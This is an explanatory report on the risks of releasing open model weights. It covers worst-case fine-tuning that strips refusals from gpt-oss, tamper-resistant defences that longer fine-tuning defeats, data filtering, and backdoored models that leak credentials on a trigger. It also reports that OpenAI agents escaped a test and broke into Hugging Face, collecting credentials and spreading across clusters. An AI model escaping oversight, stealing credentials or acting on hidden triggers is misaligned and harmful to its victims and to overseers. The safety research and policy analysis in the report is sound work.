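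For the paper "Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs", OpenAI researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the company's two gpt-oss models, to see what an attacker could do with it. They assumed the attacker had technical skill, strong training tools and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not build such a model from scratch. Using OpenAI's own reinforcement learning software, they first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it separately in biology and cybersecurity.

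For biology, the researchers trained the model on public question sets and material made with experts, and had it practice searching the web. The trained model beat the approximate expert score of 20% on long written answers about biological threats, while the released model scored about zero because it refused to answer. The trained model still fell short of the experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had built a dataset to improve that skill.

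OpenAI also compared the trained gpt-oss with o3, one of its closed models. The version of o3 used for biology did not refuse requests either. The trained gpt-oss scored one point better than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and worse on the other three. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit, it did about as well as o3 on average and roughly 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web access.

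The training did little to improve the model's cybersecurity performance. The researchers used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on harder, professional challenges rose slightly, but by less than the margin of error, and it stayed below o3's. In simulated networks that required a sequence of steps, every model scored zero unless it received hints. Most failures occurred because the model managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising ideas too soon, not because it lacked hacking knowledge.

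An attacker can partly make up for this by trying repeatedly. Wallace and colleagues estimate that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That may be practical for someone searching public code for flaws on their own computer, but that many attempts would attract attention on a live system.

OpenAI classes a model as "High" in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the trained model did not reach High in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. The researchers also found that another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Both findings contributed to the decision to release gpt-oss.

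Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they underestimated what an attacker could do with other open models, because they gave gpt-oss extra training and better tools but tested its rivals as released. The comparison therefore probably overstates how much gpt-oss added to the danger. Other limitations make gpt-oss look safer. The training sets were small and included no real, previously unknown software flaws, the tools were basic, and the researchers didn't try training gpt-oss on the dangerous biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. A real attacker also has years to try methods that didn't exist in August 2025.

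When developers judge each new open model against the models already available, every release can look acceptable while small increases in danger add up. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider the absolute risk.

OpenAI wanted to release the model, so it had an interest in the outcome, though SecureBio's involvement provided some outside evidence. The test is still far more informative than a refusal rate, and other developers could copy it. But its reassuring result applies to one model from 2025. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might eventually reach High if progress continued, and that developers would then need ways to stop people from retraining models for certain tasks.

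### Safeguards meant to resist retraining

Researchers have proposed many such methods, usually called tamper-resistant safeguards. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, surveyed fifteen and sorted them by how they are meant to hinder an attacker. Some are designed to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour at all. Others let it learn but are designed to ruin its general abilities in the process, leaving the attacker with a model that complies but is useless.

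One common approach is to rehearse the attack. While building the defence, the developer briefly trains a copy of the model on harmful examples, sees what happens, and adjusts the original to make that training less successful. In simplified form, the developer minimises

L(θ) = L_normal(θ) + λR(θ′)

where θ is the list of weights the developer will release, L_normal rewards ordinary helpful and safe behaviour, θ′ is the list of weights after the rehearsed attack, R is a penalty for the result the developer wants to prevent, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. R can be high if the attacked model has become harmful, or if it is still good at ordinary tasks.

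The simulated attack has to be short because the developer repeats it many times during training. Some methods simulate a single step, but an attacker who has the finished model can take as many as he likes. Other methods protect the model against limited changes to its weights or activations, or try to remove harmful information from its internal representations, but their developers also have to guess in advance what an attacker will do.

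Zloczower and colleagues tested how much this matters by training for longer. They applied six defences to each of four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful requests with harmful answers. They did this at three learning rates, which made 72 runs. Each run took 3,375 steps, going through the data three times in batches of eight. A scoring model rated the usefulness of answers to 1,000 other harmful requests on a scale from 0 to 1.

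In all 72 runs, the defended model was more harmful at the end than at release. The average increase of 0.372 is more informative than that count, which includes increases as small as 0.022. The defences made almost no difference for Llama 3.1 at the highest learning rate, where the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended model finished at 0.528.

Outcomes varied much more on the other models. Four runs at the highest learning rate show the range. Ability here means average accuracy on 600 general questions.

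| Defence and model | Harmfulness | Ability, release → end |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama 2 | Rose from 0.013 to 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | Rose from 0.028 to 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | Peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | Never exceeded 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on the model defended with Vaccine made it more harmful and more capable. CTRAP is meant to destroy the model's abilities during an attack, but the model lost only seven points of accuracy. VAA did better. On Qwen3, it left the attacker with a much weaker model, and on Zephyr it kept harmfulness low at every learning rate tested. However, the VAA version of Zephyr scored 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 for the undefended model, so honest users would also get a weaker model.

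Zloczower and colleagues tested six of the fifteen defences, running each combination only once and with one set of harmful examples. They can't say whether VAA would hold on Zephyr under a longer attack. Their test was also fairly gentle, because they changed only how long the attacker trained. An earlier study they cite overturned claims about two defences by changing details such as the random seed or the training data. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, found that methods other than fine-tuning also defeat some of these defences.

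These defences may still be worth using if they barely reduce the model's performance, because they stop attackers who give up early. But a developer shouldn't release a model that would be dangerous without its refusals and rely on one of these defences to keep it safe. Someone who has the data and software for 100 steps of training needs little more than electricity and time to run another 3,000.

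### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold information it has learned. A developer can instead try to prevent the model from learning that information. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this approach by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. One model was trained on the full dataset, and the others on versions with biology documents related to possible weapons removed.

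The filter had up to two stages. First, a program flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. More than 90% of documents weren't flagged and were kept without further checks. The strictest version discarded every flagged document, which removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of training. A gentler version sent some of the flagged documents to a small language model trained to distinguish worrying documents from ordinary biology, and kept those it classified as harmless. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training.

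The researchers measured knowledge with harmless questions on subjects related to biological weapons. The filtered models did no better than chance when they had to judge each possible answer separately. On general tests outside biology, they did about as well as the unfiltered model.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over roughly 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with the best existing safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid one of those safeguards. An honest modifier like the shop is therefore less likely to remove the protection from a filtered model by accident.

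The attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, so running 10,000 steps is not a great obstacle. O'Brien and colleagues expect the training data to be harder to obtain. An attacker can remove refusals with a few thousand examples of compliance, but to restore missing knowledge, the attacker must first find material that contains it. The documents and questions they used had cost their creators more than $200,000 to produce, and were a relatively harmless substitute for the data a real attacker would need.

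The main objection to filtering is that a model can still use dangerous material if someone puts it in the context. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions, each accompanied by a scientific abstract that contained the answer. The filtered models did well on these questions, but they failed them when the researchers added a second safeguard, which disrupts the model's processing of harmful text. No model withstood fine-tuning and the abstracts combined.

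How much this weakens the case for filtering depends on what the attacker already has. O'Brien and colleagues argue that the model adds little for an attacker who can find the right document, because he can also read it himself. That argument is more convincing when he needs a single fact than when he is a novice with fifty difficult papers, which a good model could explain and connect for him. The researchers tested whether a model could pick an answer out of an abstract, so their results don't show how well a filtered model would do at that harder job.

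Filtering also works only for some kinds of harm. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it can remove precise knowledge found in a small share of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to comply with bad requests. Writing a scam message, for example, requires no rare facts. Kawin Ethayarajh, an academic quoted by The Irish Times, worries that a model that has never seen dangerous material may be "naive" and fail to recognise when someone is using it for harm.

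OpenAI's experience with gpt-oss was less encouraging. The company filtered out hazardous material and also roughly halved several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which had similar general abilities but had been trained without the halving, and found no clear difference in biology. The two results don't necessarily conflict. If a fact appears in 40 documents, halving the collection still leaves about 20 that teach it, while the *Deep Ignorance* filter was meant to remove them all. The gpt-oss comparison was also less controlled, because it involved two different models, whereas O'Brien and colleagues changed only the data.

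The *Deep Ignorance* models were small, weaker than other open models of their size, and had not been trained as assistants. The same filter may not work as well on a model a hundred times larger, which might infer the missing facts from the rest of its training data. In the same study, adding false information about biological threats to the training data often increased the filtered models' scores. Of the safeguards here that stay with a downloaded model, filtering still has the best evidence. Its biggest practical drawback is that a developer has to decide what to leave out before the most expensive part of training begins.

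### Safeguards the deployer adds

A company that runs a product on public weights still controls its own copy of the model. If a shop runs a chatbot this way, its customers can type questions but can't change the shop's copy. The shop can therefore use the same safeguards as a hosted provider, such as filtering answers, keeping logs and blocking a customer who keeps asking for something dangerous.

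Before adding anything, the shop should make sure it has the right file. A copy of a well-known model from an unfamiliar account may have lost its refusals or may contain a backdoor. Help Net Security reports that ProjectDiscovery, a security company, used a public dataset and one rented graphics processor to hide a backdoor in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. When the trigger appeared while the model was working as a coding assistant, the model leaked a project's credentials. In another experiment, Pillar Security and Fujitsu planted a backdoor by changing about 0.02% of a model's parameters.

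In their October 2026 guidance, NVIDIA and Microsoft tell companies to "establish provenance before behavior". Companies should use a cryptographic signature to check that the model file matches the one the developer published, and should record a missing signature as an unresolved risk. Behavioural tests are still needed because the original may have faults of its own, but they can't replace the signature check because they can miss a hidden trigger.

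Checking the file also affects how many harmful answers the shop's filter has to catch. Suppose the original model answers 10% of harmful requests and the filter catches 90% of those answers. Users then receive answers to 1% of harmful requests. If the shop has unknowingly installed a modified copy that answers 80% of harmful requests, the same filter lets through answers to 8%.

The deployer can also give the model more safety training. Scale AI's *Hardening Nemotron at the Model Layer* (2026) describes doing this to NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. In its example, an analyst at a defence agency runs a model on a network with no outside connection. She may need a summary of news about an accident at a chemical plant, which the model should write, but it should not explain how to cause such an accident.

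Scale measured both risk and unnecessary refusals with a test called FORTRESS, which contains 500 dangerous requests and 500 harmless ones that look similar. It trained a model called Nemotron 3.5 Lightning on example answers, then on preferences between answers. When the model reasoned before replying, the first stage of training reduced its risk score on the dangerous requests from 25.8 to 20.8 without adding refusals. After the second stage, the risk score was 15.3, but the share of harmless requests the model refused had risen from its original 8.0% to 12.5%. A deployer who cares a lot about unnecessary refusals might therefore stop after the first stage.

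Reasoning before answering improved safety more than the extra training did. The trained model scored 38.1 without reasoning, much worse than the untrained model's 25.8 with reasoning. A company that turned reasoning off to get faster answers could lose more safety than it had gained from the training.

Another experiment trained a larger Nemotron model, Bolt, to refuse requests to profile people, such as guessing which job candidates were born abroad. Bolt refused 8% of these requests before training and 59% afterwards, so it still went along with about four in ten. After training, it still completed 99.8% of matching tasks that involved no profiling. The training took 27 hours of processor time and cost about $186. Even a small company could afford that, though it would also need someone to write the examples and tests.

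Scale has a commercial interest in these results because it sells training data and services. It also wrote FORTRESS, supplied much of the training data and reported the scores. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk Controls for Open Models* lists Scale among the partners in Model Risk Bench, a set of tests and training methods that NVIDIA launched on 1 December, the day Scale published its results. NVIDIA also makes Nemotron, sells the chips that run it and helped write the guidance that defines the risks. These interests don't mean the numbers are wrong, and Scale did report the extra refusals, but a company deciding whether to rely on this training should repeat the tests on its own requests. Artificial Analysis, an independent benchmarking company, now runs a safety index that covers open and closed models. The index should make some comparisons easier, although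 it uses NVIDIA and Microsoft's list of risks.

Extra training of this kind protects a deployed model from people who can only send it messages. It does little against someone who has the weights, because that person can download the original Nemotron instead of using Scale's version. The protection may still be enough for the analyst's agency, which controls the computers, chose the file and knows who is using the model. This puts the agency in much the same position as a provider of a closed model. Like that provider, it faces a risk from its own staff, so it should limit who can replace the file.

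## The dispute over releasing weights

In July 2026 a long-running argument about open weights became a public quarrel among AI companies. On 16 July the Chinese company Moonshot AI unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic. Some US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese models, and a group of American technology companies published a defence of open weights in general. The public dispute was over what a developer should have to do before publishing a powerful model, and few participants wanted an outright ban.

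### The case for release

The companies made their case in an open letter dated 24 July, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which Microsoft hosts on its website. Much of it is about the control customers gain by holding the weights. They can keep their data to themselves, adapt the model and run it wherever they like. The shop will lose any GPT-4.1 variant when OpenAI retires the base model, but it can keep using a tuned copy of gpt-oss as long as it has a computer that can run it.

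The signatories also expect open weights to increase competition, because any company with servers can offer an open-weight model to customers. *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, a proposal from the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compared prices while testing models' hacking skills for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. At advertised prices, Anthropic's Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 a task on tasks that it and the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro both solved every time, while DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28, a price also available to attackers.

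Researchers need weights for some safety work. For example, Qi and colleagues' work on the opening words of refusals depended on models with public weights. AISI says some of its safety research requires access to weights. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a former technology adviser in the Biden White House, said in Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) that losing access to Chinese models would be a big problem for research.

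The letter's most disputed argument is that attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability to detect and study attacks. The signatories add that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't see, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

The signatories admit that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, and that "modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse", but they still oppose prohibition. They ask the government to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions. They also want protections to address demonstrated harms. If the weights are already public, such protections may come too late to prevent more of the same harm.

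The comparison with open-source software has a similar weakness. When volunteers fix a flaw in a web browser, users install the new version because it protects them, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to install a safer one.

### Who signed the letter

The copy of the open letter in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July, lists 25 organisations, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mistral. Google and OpenAI first abstained but joined over the following weekend, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). On 28 July, eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests* (2026) reported more than 50 companies. PPC Land listed 77 organisations as signing on 24 July, but Nvidia's shorter list suggests that most signed later. Willison's *Open letters about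 AI development* (2026) gave a total of 235 on 2 August, and Microsoft reported more than 270 the next day.

The growing list of signatories shows how much of the industry opposed restrictions. It is little evidence of whether the letter is right about security, since many of the signatories would profit from wider use of open models. Nvidia could sell more chips, as Shepard (2026) points out in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*. Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers that run open models, and Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Other signatories, such as Uber and Spotify, are better known as buyers of software, and buyers benefit from cheaper models and more suppliers.

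OpenAI and Google have mixed interests because they publish some weights but make much of their money from closed models. Two days before the letter appeared, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and that closed-model companies stood to gain from scrutiny of open models. OpenAI's later signature was at most a partial reversal, because its spokesperson had already said that China's progress was no argument against openness and had asked for a national framework for evaluating new models.

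Anthropic did not sign the open-weights letter, although Amazon did. State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026) describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

### Amodei's case for conditions

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a statement the company published on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He agreed with the letter that open weights widen access and give customers more control.

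He argues for conditions because safeguards, monitoring and recall are lost after release. For these reasons he thinks open-weight models may carry more risk of cyberattacks and biological attacks than closed ones. But he argues that banning American businesses from using them wouldn't help, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

He proposed three measures instead. Two concern China and would keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of the country and crack down on industrial-scale distillation, in which a developer trains its model on huge numbers of answers from another developer's model. The third is mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, before release. He said the tests would have to be global to work, so China would need to take part.

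Amodei rejected the letter's claim that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely, citing biology. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using materials that are easy to get. Defenders would then need years to develop, test and manufacture a vaccine and deliver it to millions of people, even if the work went well. Defenders may fare better in cybersecurity, where a programmer can sometimes fix a flaw in an afternoon, though many organisations take months to install the fix.

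He wants tests to settle such questions, but a test can settle only part of this one. It can measure whether a model can find a software flaw, but not how many attackers and defenders will use the model or how quickly the defenders will act on what they find.

Anthropic sells closed models, and Amodei conceded that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, though he said this had never been his goal. His own proposals could also help Anthropic. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, has alleged that Moonshot built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable model, so a crackdown on distillation could hold back a rival. Large companies can also afford mandatory tests more easily than small ones. Exempting less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would reduce that advantage, and Amodei welcomed industry proposals to do so.

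### What happened at Hugging Face

The July attack on Hugging Face, only days before the letter, was a real example of the letter's claim about defenders. OpenAI's agents ran code through a malicious dataset, collected credentials and spread to several internal clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how its staff used AI to work out what the agents had done.

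The attackers had left a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse it with leading commercial models, which *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies as Claude Opus and Fable. The log was full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on Hugging Face's own computers. They reconstructed the attack in hours instead of days, without sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company.

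The incident is good evidence that an open-weight model can help a defender when a closed one won't. Hugging Face concluded that defenders should have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. But the company signed the open letter and its business depends on open models, so it had a reason to publicize what happened. It also said the incident was no argument against safeguards on hosted models.

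The case can't show that defenders gain more than attackers overall. Anyone planning a break-in could download GLM-5.2 as easily as Hugging Face did. Most victims have fewer computers and AI specialists than Hugging Face, so they might not be able to run such a model in an emergency. A count of how often each side relied on open models across hundreds of attacks would be much stronger evidence than this one case.

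A provider might also have solved the problem without releasing weights, by checking the identity of security teams in advance and relaxing its filters for them, as Anthropic does for approved users of Mythos 5.1. But Hugging Face would still have had to send its credentials to another company, and it would have needed approval before that weekend.

The agents had escaped from a test at OpenAI, so keeping the weights private did not prevent the attack, which supports the signatories' case. But OpenAI could work with outside advisers to establish what its agents had done (OpenAI, 2026), and it could not have done so for a modified model running on a stranger's computer.

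### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of releasing a model's weights is the harm expected if the developer publishes them minus the harm expected if it doesn't. Arguments about open weights often wrongly count every misuse of a model as harm caused by its release, when some attackers would have succeeded without it.

Suppose criminals break into 1,000 small companies a year. A developer publishes a model, and the next year criminals use it in 400 break-ins, but the total rises only to 1,030. If nothing else changed, the release's marginal risk was 30 additional break-ins, because the other 370 would have happened with older tools. If defenders also used the model and the total fell to 980, the marginal risk would be negative, even if criminals still used it in 400 break-ins.

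Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed a way to make this comparison. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises it in six steps, applied here to the break-ins:

1. Specify the threat: who attacks which companies, and how.
2. Estimate the risk without the open model, such as the 1,000 break-ins.
3. Examine the defences companies already have.
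4. Look for evidence of how much the release would add.
5. Work out how hard it would be to defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and how uncertain they are.

The steps help explain why people who agree on the facts still disagree about release. Almost any capable model seems to pose a serious threat if the analysis stops after the first step, while someone who considers only existing tools may overlook how hard the extra attacks would be to stop. Kapoor and colleagues found that earlier studies had covered different parts of the framework under different assumptions, and that the research was insufficient to establish the marginal risk for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The evidence has improved only slowly. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, published in November 2026, most evaluations still do not systematically compare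 models with what is already available.

Thinking Machines did make that comparison before it released its Inkling models in July 2026. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes the company's own tests, tests by four outside organisations, and a worst-case study similar to OpenAI's for gpt-oss. Even after being trained not to refuse requests, the Inkling models were no more useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks than open models people could already download. The company also considered whether handling images and sound, or being easy to customise, would make them easier to misuse. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

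Thinking Machines had a commercial reason to reach that conclusion, because it sells fine-tuning of open models through its Tinker service. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that customers could tune Inkling there. The outside testers make the result more credible, although the company itself published the summary.

A comparison with existing open models is also easy to pass for every developer except the first to reach a new level of capability. If Kimi K3 can already carry out an attack, most of the marginal risk came with K3, and another model that can do the same adds little. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that small increases also compound. Ten releases that each raise the risk by 3% raise it by 34% in total.

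### How far open models are behind

When an open model catches up with a closed one, anyone can use the same abilities without the closed model's monitoring and filters. How much this matters depends partly on how long defenders have had to prepare.

AISI estimated how far open models lag behind closed ones at cyberattacks by matching each open model with the closed model that performed about as well. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before it. AISI therefore put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

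Suppose a closed model finds a new way into hospital computers, and a hospital needs six months to replace the vulnerable equipment. If open models are ten months behind closed ones, the hospital would finish before an open model could find the same way in, but if they are four months behind, attackers could have an unmonitored model for the last two months of the work. If an open model found it first, the hospital would have no warning from closed models. Release conditions that were reasonable in 2025 may therefore be too lax for an open model that arrives after a shorter gap.

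The estimate is rough. AISI has more confidence in the results from the short tasks than in those from the simulated networks, which have no staff defending them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to improve their performance. The gap could widen again. The closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made unusually large gains in April 2026, and GLM-5.2's results don't show how soon open models will match those gains.

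Kimi K3 narrowed the gap with closed models, but a joint assessment by AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, found it well below the newest ones (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). According to TechInformed, K3 reached step 17 of a simulated network attack on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. The later steps are harder, so these numbers can't be converted into a lag in months. The testers concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own once someone had given it access. The Decoder reported that K3's safeguards didn't stop it from helping with attacks.

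The gap also varies by subject. In August 2025, gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biology knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026). A policy of waiting a fixed number of months after each closed model before releasing weights would give defenders very little protection in subjects where open models had already caught up.

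Both sides use AISI's estimate. AISI treats it as a reason for defenders to hurry, while the Manhattan Institute cites it as evidence that China is catching up and that America should publish more weights. A country could both strengthen its defences and release more models, but releasing the models first would increase the risk.

### Between a ban and free release

People have proposed several ways to release some weights but not others, or to release them later:

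| Option | Who gets the weights | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold | Everyone, if the model tests below a set level of danger | Tests can miss what later modifiers achieve |
| Delayed release | Everyone, once defenders have had time to prepare | A competitor may publish a similar model first |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations | One leaked copy makes the model public |
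| Safe harbour | Everyone, on a schedule, after independent tests | Developers can turn down the bargain |

A capability threshold is closest to what Amodei wants. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, recommended criteria for deciding which models need testing before release. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reserves its most intensive tests, outside audits and monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones. This would exempt most developers. However, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 are weaker at cybersecurity than the best closed models, so a developer could avoid the strictest requirements while publishing a model that can attack company networks.

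The Washington Examiner opinion piece *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* argues that a test of an open-weight model would be obsolete within days because people would modify the model into thousands of variants. Testers can answer much of this objection by first fine-tuning the model to simulate the worst case, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. But they can't anticipate every tool that people will later combine with the model, so passing a test should not count as a permanent guarantee. Tech Brew suggests that the ease of removing safeguards may be one reason a White House plan for voluntary testing left out open-weight models.

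A threshold also needs a consequence for models that fail to meet it. *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) proposes banning them and enforcing the ban through hosting sites and cloud companies. Critics reply that weights spread around the world in minutes. MacCarthy's plan is most convincing for a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro, which few people can run without renting computers. It would be much less effective at restricting a model like Muse Glimmer, which can run on a Mac.

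Delaying release would give defenders more time. Thinking Machines proposes giving a few users monitored access first, then opening the model to the public on its own servers, then offering hosted fine-tuning, and only then publishing the weights. It would move to the next stage only when the evidence supported doing so, and it might never publish the weights of some models. The company says it hasn't yet decided what evidence would be enough. The hosted fine-tuning stage would also bring customers to Tinker, its fine-tuning service.

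Delaying a release achieves little if another developer publishes an equally capable model in the meantime. An American company that had held back a model as capable as K3 until December would mostly have inconvenienced its own customers. Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that China may limit exports of its most advanced models, so American companies could lose less by waiting.

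Vetted access works best for defenders who apply early. Anthropic gave a small group of organisations access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing to let them strengthen their defences before any public release. Thinking Machines would also let approved defenders fine-tune models and let safety researchers examine the models' internals. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* suggests that developers might one day give some weights only to verified users, for approved purposes. Access through the developer's servers is safer because the developer can end it. An organisation that holds the weights can work on its own machines, as Hugging Face did, but one careless employee could release them to everyone.

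The Manhattan Institute proposes an antitrust safe harbour for AI companies that agree to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule. Companies want such a law so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation without facing penalties for working with competitors. Each model would have to pass an independent risk evaluation before release. Developers, who now often choose Chinese models, could then plan around American releases. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

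The institute sells no AI models but generally favours competition. Its plan would give start-ups and hosting companies a steady supply of models they hadn't paid to develop, and the large developers would get legal protection in return for giving away models they could otherwise sell. The released models would have to be good enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and of limited use to anyone copying the developer's methods. The institute accepts that few models may meet all three conditions. Even fewer would if the gap between Chinese models and the developers' best kept shrinking, because a company would have to publish something close to its best product to compete.

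*US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) proposes that the government pay developers instead. The government would promise money in advance for American open models that met set standards of performance and safety, and pay only on delivery. Hedlin thinks this would cost tens of billions of dollars. The payments would give developers a reason to invest in safeguards that are hard to remove, which customers of a free model rarely pay for. The government would still need a reliable test of whether those safeguards worked.

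## Who is legally responsible for a modified model

Most proposals for conditions on release focus on the developer who first publishes a model, but the law also has to deal with whoever modifies it later. In the European Union, a modifier takes on a model developer's duties only after doing far more extra training than a small business would do. But a modifier who puts a lightly tuned model to a sensitive use, such as ranking job applicants, can still take on heavy duties. California and New York regulate only the developers of the very largest models, and US federal law has no general rule about modifiers.

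### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

The EU's AI Act places duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model. The provider is whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under their own name. As a rule of thumb, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (single calculations) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk", and its provider must also test it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it from theft.

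Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Act doesn't say who has these duties after someone fine-tunes a model. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

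The test applies only when someone other than the original provider modifies the model. When the original provider trains its own model further, before or after release, the guidelines treat the result as the same model. If OpenAI trained its April 2025 update from the same base as the earlier GPT-4o, the update would not count as a new model, but OpenAI would have to keep the documentation up to date. The provider of a model with systemic risk also has to keep reassessing that risk.

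Who counts as the modifier is less clear when fine-tuning is hosted. If the shop tunes Llama on Microsoft's machines, the shop chooses the examples and Microsoft runs the training, but neither developed the original model. The guidelines leave such cases to be assessed individually and say that control over the weights may be an important factor. That suggests Microsoft is the modifier, but the shop can't be sure of that.

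The European Commission's guidelines set out the interpretation of the AI Act that it will enforce, but they aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The Commission published the guidelines on 18 July 2025. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update, dates them to 2026 but describes the same 10²³ threshold. The Commission's *General FAQ* also gives the one-third test.

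### Working out the threshold

An engineer can estimate the operations needed for training with a standard formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data, counting repeats. Processing each token takes about two operations per weight, and computing and applying the gradients takes about four more. LoRA needs closer to four in total, because the software doesn't compute gradients for the frozen weights.

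Suppose a company fine-tunes a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 million tokens. That takes

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 10,000,000 = 4.2 × 10¹⁸

operations. If the original training took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁴. The company would have to do about 240,000 times as much training to reach it. For the same model, other amounts of training compare as follows:

| Tokens | Operations | Position under the guidelines |
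|---|---|---|
| 80,000 (the shop's 400 examples, twice) | 3.4 × 10¹⁶ | About 30 million times below the threshold |
| 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | About 240,000 times below |
| 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² | Reaches the fallback threshold, used when the original figure is unknown |
| 2.4 trillion | 10²⁴ | Reaches the threshold |

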